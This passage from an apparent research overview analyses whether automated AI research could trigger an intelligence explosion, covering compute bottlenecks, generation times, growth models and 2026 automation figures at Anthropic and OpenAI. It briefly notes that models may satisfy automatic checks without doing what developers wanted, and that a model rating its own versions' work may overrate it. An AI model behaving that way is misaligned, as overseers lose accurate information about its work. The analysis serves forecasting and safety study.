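That projection depends on λ as well as *r*. Suppose *r* stays the same but λ is 0.5, because duplicated work wastes much of the extra labour. β is then about 0.36, and each doubling takes 91% as long as the last. Progress still takes over three and a half years to become ten times as fast, and by then the software has to be more than ten million times as efficient. Progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, but a slow acceleration could run into physical limits before it amounts to an explosion.

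### Why human research may be a poor guide

One problem with the data, as with λ, is that paper counts for one field miss useful work in others. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", an idea that owed much to computer vision. If the other fields grew more slowly than the counted field, total research effort also grew more slowly than the data suggest, and the true *r* is higher.

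Growing computing power, which also complicates the estimate of λ, probably biases *r* the other way. Chan and colleagues note, for example, that the transformer brings large gains at high levels of training compute but fairly small ones at low levels. Forethought adds that each new scale of computing may have opened up new easy discoveries, which would stop happening if hardware stayed fixed. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger. If the hardware stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of what they have.

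The step from software to labour is also uncertain. *L* = *C* × *A* is most natural if *A* measures how efficiently a model runs, since doubling that efficiency lets a company run twice as many copies on the same hardware. The estimates for AI mostly measure how efficiently developers can train a model, and developers usually use gains in training efficiency to build a better model rather than to run more copies. Nobody knows how many extra researchers a better model is worth. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that could barely hold a conversation, would arguably have little impact. If greater intelligence is worth much more than greater numbers, the human record understates the feedback. But measured intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would point to a lower *r*.

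Current AI agents also seem to run out of ideas sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People spent about $2,500 of labour on each 1% speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. The result for the agents comes from a single run, and better models may keep finding improvements for longer. But if automated researchers mostly find the easy improvements, the depletion effect will be stronger for them than it was for the people in the historical data.

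*r* must eventually fall below 1, because there is a limit to how efficient software can become on a fixed set of computers. Forethought sees no good reason to expect that limit to be only slightly above the level of the first systems that can do all AI research, since human intelligence is unlikely to be the highest possible.

Burtsev's model shows how a limit could end the acceleration well before software reaches it. Let *x* measure progress from today's capability, at 0, to the limit of present methods, at 1. In his reference case, research gets harder at a rate of 2/(1 − *x*). If the feedback has a constant strength of 3, the ratio of feedback to difficulty starts at 1.5, so improvements build on one another. The ratio falls to 1 when *x* reaches one-third. After that, each improvement leads to less than one more, with two-thirds of the distance still to go. A new approach to AI could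 start another round of acceleration by moving the limit further away or strengthening the feedback.

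## Limits set by computing power and data

Researchers test most ideas in AI by training a model and measuring how well it does. Experimental compute is the computing power spent on these tests, as distinct from training or running the finished model. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips per researcher. If a million AIs replace those researchers and the company buys no more chips, each AI gets a tenth of a chip. The AIs can think of far more ideas than the people did, but they can't run more experiments of the same size. They also need chips to run on, which may leave fewer for experiments.

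### Where a laboratory's computing power goes

Experiments already use most of the computing power that AI companies buy for research. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, using press reports of documents shown to investors. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on running models and about $5 billion on research and training. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion, or 10%, paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments, generating data, basic research and unreleased models. These numbers are rough, partly because the documents included forecasts for the last months of the year.

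Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they went public in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final training runs accounted for about 23% of MiniMax's spending on research computing and 12% of Z.ai's. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

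If a company split its computing power as OpenAI did, cancelling its final runs would give it only about 11% more for everything else. There is no similar breakdown for 2026, but according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. AI models that do research are also starting to compete with experiments for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but OpenAI did not disclose its current size.

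### Substitutes and complements

A shortage of chips matters less if researchers can make up for it by thinking harder. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can largely replace the other (an elasticity of substitution, *e*, above 1), and complements if each is of little use without the other (*e* below 1).

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) added experimental compute to Jones's equation for research. They assumed that AI can do all the work of human researchers and that the supply of chips is fixed, then worked out the conditions under which software progress would keep accelerating.

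| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|
| *e* above 1 | *r* must be above 1 |
| *e* exactly 1 | *r* multiplied by labour's share of the effect must be above 1 |
| *e* below 1 | β must be below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

When *e* is 1, labour's share is about a third on Ho and Whitfill's figures, so *r* would have to be above 3. When *e* is below 1, the available chips cap research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier. But then a fixed number of human researchers would already be enough to produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

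A ceiling could still leave room for a large speed-up. If computing power has weight *w* in the mix, unlimited labour raises research effort by at most

(1/*w*)^(*e*/(1 − *e*)).

With equal weights and *e* at 0.5, research can at most double in speed. With *e* at about 0.83, the limit is 32-fold. Tom Davidson of Forethought calculates a speed-up of about 30-fold for this case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* At that pace, five years of progress would take two months. But if computing power has a weight of two-thirds, the limit falls from 32-fold to less than 8-fold. A shortage of chips, like the tasks that machines can't do, is a stronger argument against singular growth than against an intelligence explosion.

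### What past spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *e* from how companies responded to changing prices. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers, so a company that can easily replace researchers with chips should have shifted heavily towards chips. When wages double relative to chip prices, a company uses about six times as much computing power per researcher if *e* is 2.58, and the same amount if *e* is 0.

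The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu combined estimates of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and the computing power used to train each company's models. They had almost no data on the computing power used for experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

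They then estimated *e* in two ways. When they measured experimental compute by the number of calculations, *e* was 2.58, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes. When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of a leading model, *e* was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which experiments and researchers would be perfect complements.

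The results conflict because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a full-sized experiment rose. Suppose calculations become half as expensive, but training a leading model takes ten times as many. An experiment of that size then costs five times as much. Suppose also that a company spends a growing share of its research budget on computing power. If research progress depends on the number of calculations, the company is spending more on something that has become cheaper, as it would if chips could replace researchers. If progress depends on full-sized experiments, the company is spending more on something that has become more expensive, which suggests that it can't do without such experiments.

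Neither estimate is strong. Assuming a constant one-third share means every company could run the same number of full-sized experiments every year, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the −0.10 estimate badly wrong. The 2.58 estimate fell to 1.49 when they used only the years from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated chip prices differently.

Companies keep buying chips even though computing power per researcher has grown enormously since 2014. This is one reason to doubt that researchers and raw computing power are strong complements, because if they were, the extra chips should have become nearly useless long ago. But the argument doesn't work if researchers are complemented by full-sized experiments rather than raw computing power, because models grew along with the supply of chips. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether experiments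 have to grow as models do, and Chan and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence to tell.

### Algorithms that need large computers

Experiments would have to be larger if the best algorithms showed their advantage only at large scale. One study estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to identify the inventions responsible, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

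Researchers took a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same score. Most components made less than a twofold difference. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older design for language models. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to a 21.7-fold improvement in training efficiency, but the measured improvement from all the changes combined was only 7.9-fold.

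The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the computing power in use by 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold total gain. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text contributed a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

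The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. A model with a trillion would be more than 30,000 times as large, so the totals for 2023 depend on extrapolating far beyond the sizes tested. The experiments measured the widening gap directly, but only in small models.

If the trend holds, some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from growth in computing power. Suppose nobody had discovered anything after the transformer, but companies had quadrupled the computing power used to train their models every year. The transformer's lead over the LSTM would have kept growing, so researchers would have measured progress in algorithms every year if they compared new models with LSTMs, but none if they compared them with the first transformers. An automated laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would miss out on this part of the progress,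 however many researchers it had.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. The usual assumption is that capability, *C*, equals algorithmic efficiency, *A*, multiplied by training compute, *T*. They consider instead

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*,

where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two numbers. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough computing power to make use of the better algorithms. Capability stays at *T*², or 10,000, until the company gets more chips.

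Few people would expect the limit to be this sharp. A company whose chip supply stopped growing would have reason to look for algorithms that suit smaller training runs, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that university laboratories already do some of this work.

### Running out of data

Data could also hold progress back. Language models have learned mostly from text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Developers also train models on examples of experts doing a task well, but people may struggle to provide useful examples for a system that is already better than they are.

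Better algorithms can partly replace data if they help a model learn more from the same text. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found most algorithmic progress has been of this kind, so they see a possible way out of the shortage. They also cite the opposite view, that most of what people call algorithmic progress came from better data. Some improvements to data are hard to repeat. For example, once a company has filtered the junk out of its training text, it can't gain much by filtering again.

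Developers increasingly use synthetic data, meaning data generated by AI systems. In mathematics, a model can attempt the same problem many times while a program checks the answers. Training then reinforces whatever led to the correct answers, so nobody has to write out a solution. The same method works for code, since a computer can run it and test the result.

Chan and colleagues think that AI research suits this approach because its results are quick to check. In biology, feedback may have to come from real experiments, which are slower, more expensive and harder to interpret. An isolated laboratory could therefore get much better at improving algorithms without learning much about medicine. Even in AI research, a system may learn to satisfy an automatic check without doing what the developers wanted.

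Making up for a shortage of data with synthetic data also requires more computing power. If a model solves a difficult problem once in 1,000 attempts, each correct solution takes about 1,000 attempts, all run on chips that could have been used for other work.

### Ways to do more with the same chips

Researchers can save experimental compute by testing ideas on small models and predicting how they will work on large ones. Results from Gundlach and colleagues give this approach some support. From their very small models, they predicted that the transformer would be about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2017, and an earlier study using a different method had estimated 60 times. But small experiments can also mislead. The original rule for dividing computing power between model size and training text was wrong partly because it came from models that were too small. Gundlach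 and colleagues estimate that following it in 2023 would have made training almost four times as expensive.

Whitfill and Wu's model allows for predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a company can run 1,000 times as many tests as it could at full size. This makes research faster but doesn't change the condition for acceleration, because the benefit comes only once. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at making these predictions.

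AI systems doing research could also choose their experiments more carefully. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. That advantage is modest, and the gain from better choices is limited. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, a researcher who never picked a failure would get 20 times as many improvements from the same chips. After that, the researcher could gain only by finding ideas that bring larger improvements.

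Forethought puts more weight on reducing the computing power each experiment needs. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold. For language models, Forethought cites an estimate that training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, the number of experiments of a given quality that the same chips could run would also double about every eight months.

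More efficient algorithms can reduce the number of chips an experiment needs, but there are two difficulties. First, Cunningham and colleagues report estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, a rate at which it doubles about every 20 months. Second, Whitfill and Wu point out that a more efficient algorithm benefits the leading model as much as the experiments. If the company uses the gain to train a more capable model on the same number of chips, a full-sized experiment still takes as many chips as before. Greater efficiency then helps only to the extent that researchers can still learn from experiments smaller than the latest model.

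A company could also try to overcome the shortage by buying more chips. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that the industry's investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so the supply of chips could not grow much faster without dramatic economic changes.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Past spending can't show how researchers would cope with a fixed supply of chips, because no leading company has had to. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill therefore propose testing it directly:

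- **Random budgets.** Give similar researchers different amounts of computing power, chosen at random, and see how many useful improvements each group finds. If those with a tenth of the chips do nearly as well, computing power is not much of a bottleneck.
- **Scaling tests.** Develop algorithms on small training runs and then try them on large ones, to find out how often the gains carry over.
- **Separating data from algorithms.** Train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, to measure how much each contributed. If most of the progress came from better data, Ho and Whitfill would think an intelligence explosion less likely.

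The drawback of random budgets is that they would leave some good researchers short of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving the budgets to AI systems that do research instead of to people, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either alone would speed up progress by half, and doubling both would double it, staff and computing power are close to perfect substitutes. If doubling either alone would not speed up progress, they are complements. Such a survey would cost very little, but the answers would be guesses about situations that few managers have experienced.

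Only a company that can afford to train a leading model can check whether an algorithm works at that size, so outsiders would depend on the AI companies to run scaling tests and publish the results. A trial with a few dozen researchers would also cover only modest changes in the ratio of researchers to chips. Full automation could change that ratio a thousandfold, and even a well-run trial might not show the effects of such a large change.

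## How the time per cycle shapes the growth

Some delays in AI research don't come from a shortage of chips. A company has to train an improved system before that system can start work on its successor, and training can take months. The equation for fully automated research omits this wait, so every gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately, and growth is singular if *r* is above 1. Adding the wait makes singular growth much harder to reach, although progress can still become very fast.

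### Four shapes of growth

Suppose an AI system's capability, *A*, starts at 2 and reaches 4 after a year. Its later growth depends on how the speed of improvement changes as *A* rises.

| Shape | Speed of improvement | Start | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | constant | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Exponential | proportional to *A* | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Faster than exponential, but not singular | proportional to *A*·log(*A*) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
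| Singular | proportional to *A*² | 2 | 4 | infinite | – |

Economists usually make the speed of improvement proportional to a power of *A*. Growth is then exponential if the power is exactly 1, but *A* reaches infinity in a finite time if the power is even slightly higher. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the absence of anything between these cases comes from the choice of equation. If the speed is instead proportional to *A*·log(*A*), *A* grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity.

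Timing the doublings shows why. When the speed is proportional to *A*², each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months, and all of them together take two years. When the speed is proportional to *A*·log(*A*) and the first doubling again takes a year, the next two together take a year, as do the next four together and the next eight together. Each doubling is still shorter than the last, but the total time grows without limit.

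Kurzweil preferred *A*·log(*A*) because, as Ord reports, he doubted that anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He thought that long-run data on computing already showed this kind of growth, with the doubling time getting shorter over the twentieth century.

The formula could arise if researchers helped one another slightly. Suppose *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each one's output is proportional to the logarithm of *A*. Going from 1,000 researchers to a million would then double the output of each. Ord finds this plausible but admits that duplicating work or running out of easy ideas could easily break this relationship.

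Singular growth can also be slow. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) gives a formula for when growth reaches infinity if the speed of improvement equals a power of *A*. Starting from a growth rate of 100% a year, this takes one year with a power of 2, ten years with a power of 1.1, and a thousand years with a power of 1.001. Growth at a speed of *A*·log(*A*) never becomes singular, but it would be faster than growth with a power of 1.001 at any level of capability that could matter in practice, because *A*·log(*A*) is larger than *A* to the power 1.001 until *A* has almost 4,000 digits.

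### When improvement comes in steps

So far *A* has risen smoothly, but real systems improve in steps. Ord compares this with the howl from a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Listeners can ignore steps that short, but a step in AI research may last months or years.

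Generation time is how long one cycle takes, from a system starting work on an improvement to the improved system starting work on the next one. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

If the generation time never changes, singular growth is impossible, because only finitely many cycles fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *A*² per year. If the gains take effect continuously, *A* becomes infinite after one year. If they take effect once a month, *A* is about 6.9 after a year, and if they take effect only at the end of the year, it is 2. With yearly cycles, *A* then goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million. This growth is far faster than exponential, but *A* never becomes infinite.

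The generation time could also get shorter as the systems improve. Ord's theorem covers this case. If the *n*th cycle takes a time *T*ₙ and raises capability by Δ*A*ₙ, growth is singular if and only if both of these hold:

- The cycle times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … add up without bound.

Ord names the condition on cycle times after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. If the condition fails, growth cannot be singular, however large the gain per cycle. Suppose the cycles take 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on, with the *n*th taking 1/*n* of a year. The total time grows without limit, so growth is not singular even if each cycle multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*.

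Suppose the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year, slightly less than 1/*n* of a year. All the cycles together take about 100 years. Growth is singular even if the *n*th cycle adds only 1/*n* to *A*, although *A* would have risen by only about 14 after a million cycles. Singular growth therefore depends mainly on how quickly the cycles shorten, rather than on how much each one achieves.

### Solomonoff's example and a floor of three months

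*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) describes an explosion driven by shorter cycles. Solomonoff observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and he assumed that this rate depended on the number of computer scientists. If machines doubled the size of that community, the cost would halve every two years instead, and the same money would then buy still more machines.

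In Solomonoff's equations, the size of the community becomes infinite after a time that depends on spending. This takes 4.6 years if the yearly budget buys, at starting prices, as much capacity as the whole human community has. It takes 11.1 years with a tenth of that budget and 21.5 years with a hundredth. Solomonoff regarded the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely.

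Ord gives a simpler version of the idea, with the same numbers as Chalmers's chip example. The first doubling of speed takes 2 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take 4 years.

If this pattern continued, the tenth doubling would take about a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes, which is too short to manufacture a chip. Suppose instead that no cycle can take less than 3 months.

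| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Time elapsed, no floor | Time elapsed, 3-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2nd | 4 times | 36 months | 36 months |
| 3rd | 8 times | 42 months | 42 months |
| 4th | 16 times | 45 months | 45 months |
| 5th | 32 times | 46.5 months | 48 months |
| 10th | 1,024 times | 47.95 months | 63 months |
| 20th | about 1 million times | just under 48 months | 93 months |

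The floor makes no difference for the first 45 months. After that, growth settles at four doublings, or 16-fold, a year. It is exponential again, so its rate no longer rises, but each doubling now takes 3 months instead of the two years it took at the start. That is still an intelligence explosion in the looser sense, even though the floor makes singular growth impossible.

Solomonoff's halving of the cycle time is also a stronger assumption than singular growth requires. The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest assumption that still produces it. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), growth is only exponential if computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, but singular if it rises with the square of knowledge. This surprised Moravec, who had expected growth in that range to be tame.

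Ord explains the result in terms of generations of machines. If the *n*th generation is *n* times as fast as the first, the cycles take 24, 12, 8, 6 months and so on, and their total length grows without limit. If it is *n*² times as fast, the cycles take 24, 6, 2.7, 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into about 3.3 years.

Both models leave out diminishing returns and the effort of coordinating a growing number of computers and people, as Hal Finney objected in comments that Hanson (1999) quotes in *Re: Hans Moravec*.

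### How long real cycles take

AI can improve AI in several ways, with cycles of very different lengths. An agent can change its scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through tasks. Ord estimates that such a cycle can take seconds. Improving a model's main training takes months. Designing a successor to the lithography that prints today's most advanced chips could take decades.

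The fast cycles can't easily make up for the slow ones. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold may find some improvements, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly because the model inside stays the same. The slow cycles may also be getting slower. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds about a year to the time it takes to build. This would delay a trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to about 2035.

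According to Epoch AI, training runs for leading language models have also lengthened, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Longer training helps make better models, but singular growth requires cycles to get shorter.

There is an economic limit to this trend, because a company that starts training later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose a company wants a model by a fixed date and trains it for *L* years. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the quality of the result is proportional to

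*L* · e^(−*gL*),

which is highest when *L* is 1/*g*. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. This makes *g* about 1.4 and the best length about 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach this limit around 2027, though the date could be anywhere from 2025 to 2029. An earlier estimate by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

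The same formula suggests that faster progress would shorten training runs. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about one month, because a model trained for longer would be out of date before it was finished.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, describe how a company could shorten its training runs and still train more capable models. Suppose a run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of 3 to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. They argue that if each run can be somewhat faster than the last, training time could eventually approach zero.

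Infinitely many training runs can fit into a finite time only if the runs keep shortening by enough. If each one takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 60 days, they all fit into 600 days. But if they take 60 days, then 45, then 37.5, halving the gap to 30 days with each run, every run is faster than the last and none takes less than 30 days. Eth and Davidson don't claim that the improvements could continue forever, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum.

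In a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson tried to estimate how much retraining would slow an explosion. He assumed that software efficiency normally has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To halve the training time as well, a company has to use one more doubling to make training faster instead of making models better. The pace then doubles after six efficiency doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

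His spreadsheet model gives a much larger delay. In one case, software reaches infinity after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it. The spreadsheet starts with a sudden jump to full automation, when a training run still takes 100 days, whereas the 20% estimate assumes that companies have already been shortening their runs as automation advanced. If the first run in the spreadsheet takes 30 days, software reaches infinity after 10 months instead of 16.

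Both calculations assume that training time can keep falling. The spreadsheet reaches infinity because its training is continuous, with no minimum time between generations. If there were any minimum, Ord's theorem would rule out the infinity.

Companies might also avoid full retraining by repeatedly improving an existing model. Chan and colleagues mention this possibility but say that nobody knows how far it can go. They also say that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back AI research.

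### From faster cycles to a plateau

Ord combines a minimum time per cycle with an upper limit on capability to sketch how an intelligence explosion might unfold. While people do all the research, capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential. Once cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches the upper limit.

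This sequence assumes that each cycle improves capability by the same percentage. If each cycle instead added a fixed amount, growth at machine speed would be linear. Ord notes that even a constant speed-up could be dangerously fast.

A ceiling may not show up in the data until capability is close to it. In the standard equation for growth that levels off, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling that *A* has reached. When *A* is at 10% of the ceiling, it still grows at 90% of its original rate. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, the first 16 doublings would look almost perfectly exponential, and most of the slowdown would come in the last three or four.

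Where the ceiling lies depends on what causes it. Ord distinguishes several possibilities:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- **Physical resources.** The solar system has one star, so a mind that needed the energy of a whole galaxy would take a very long time to build.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
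- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network, the kind of program behind today's models, may be far worse than some other design running on the same computers.
- **Data.** People have never written down much of what they know, so a very intelligent system might be unable to learn some skills.
- **The starting point.** The first system may have flaws that stop its successors from getting near any of the other limits.

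Progress could also stall because the systems become too large or complicated to improve. Most of these limits would stop an explosion well short of the nearly perfect mind that writers sometimes assume it would produce. Two explosions could end at very different levels if they started from different technologies.

### How the result depends on the measure

Whether growth looks faster than exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. In the third row of the first table, *A* goes from 2 to 4, 16 and 256. If we counted doublings since *A* was 1, the score would go from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth. As with chess ratings, nobody can say which scale is right, so Cunningham and colleagues track algorithmic efficiency instead.

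Singular growth depends less on the scale. If *A* becomes infinite on a certain date, the logarithm of *A* becomes infinite on the same date. But two measures can both become infinite only if both are unbounded. Suppose one measure is the average number of tasks an AI completes per mistake, and another is the percentage of tasks it gets right. As the first goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, the second goes from about 90% to 99% to 99.9%. If the first became infinite, the second would reach 100%.

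Ord warns that METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. This metric is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of tasks in the test, but it could still be poor at learning from experience or at creative work, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power.

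Unlimited efficiency might not bring unlimited ability either. Even with unlimited computing power, a system trained on problems with checkable answers might do badly on problems where nobody has a clear way to judge the results. A narrow measure could therefore show singular growth without general intelligence growing comparably.

### Why early growth rates reveal little

Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year and finite on every later date, whereas in the economists' usual equation, accelerating growth has to reach infinity by some date. The rate could also stop rising at 30% because the cycles couldn't get any shorter.

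More precise data might not help. In the last two rows of the first table, *A* after two years is 16 in one and infinite in the other. Yet the two curves differ by at most about 0.3% throughout the first year, and real measurements of AI capability are much less accurate than that.

The length of the cycles gives more direct evidence, but it has the same limitation. In Solomonoff's example, the first four doublings take as long with the 3-month floor as without it. Three months before the supposed infinity, an observer who had timed every cycle could not tell whether the cycles would keep getting shorter or level off at three months. Under Ord's theorem, whether growth is singular depends on the sum of all the cycle times, including future ones, so no record of past cycles can settle the question.

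Ord therefore suggests looking for causes of a floor as well as tracking the trend in growth. Engineers may be able to say which steps in training a model must happen in sequence and how far each could be shortened. He also proposes requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's main training and its later training on problems with checkable answers.

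## How much of AI research is automated now

By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at Anthropic, while people still directed the research. AI's share of the research work as a whole is harder to measure. Companies count lines of code, working hours and finished tasks, outsiders test how long a task AI agents can complete, and researchers estimate how much faster they work with AI. An intelligence explosion depends on the pace at which models improve, and several of these numbers have risen much faster than that pace.

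### Code and working hours

The share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Cunningham and colleagues also report that Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Lines of code are a poor measure of research. Suppose an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day still writes them, and an AI agent adds 900 lines of extra tests and one-off charts. AI now writes 90% of the code and the number of lines has risen tenfold, but the engineer's original work goes no faster. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, made a similar argument in October 2025. It guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because so much of the easily produced extra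 code has very little value.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and that the company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

Working hours are also easy to misread. Agents at Anthropic worked more hours than employees for the first time in March 2026. By August, interactive agents, which employees direct as they go, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for someone to answer a question or approve a step. If the six hours include the waiting, the agents were active for about 1.2 hours per human hour.

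Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than comparing different people, although employees may adopt a tool just when they have a lot of work that suits it. Human attention is now the limit on output. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Setting up, directing and supervising AI made up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

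### The work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level at which Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

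Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. An AL5 system would independently notice a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution.

Anthropic's models produced these ratings by reading internal records such as Slack messages. A model may overrate the work of other versions of itself. The records are also incomplete, because a researcher may spend a morning deciding which experiment to run and record only the instruction to the agent. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large for these errors to fully explain, but the exact level is uncertain.

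Automating 26% of AI research would not speed it up much on its own. If the 26% is a share of working time and AI now does that work instantly, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Any larger gain would have to come from the work that people and AI do together.

Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time. That is far fewer than the millions of researcher-equivalents that a leading company's computers could in theory support.

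### An automated intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and direct the work. The company based this judgement on its own measurements.

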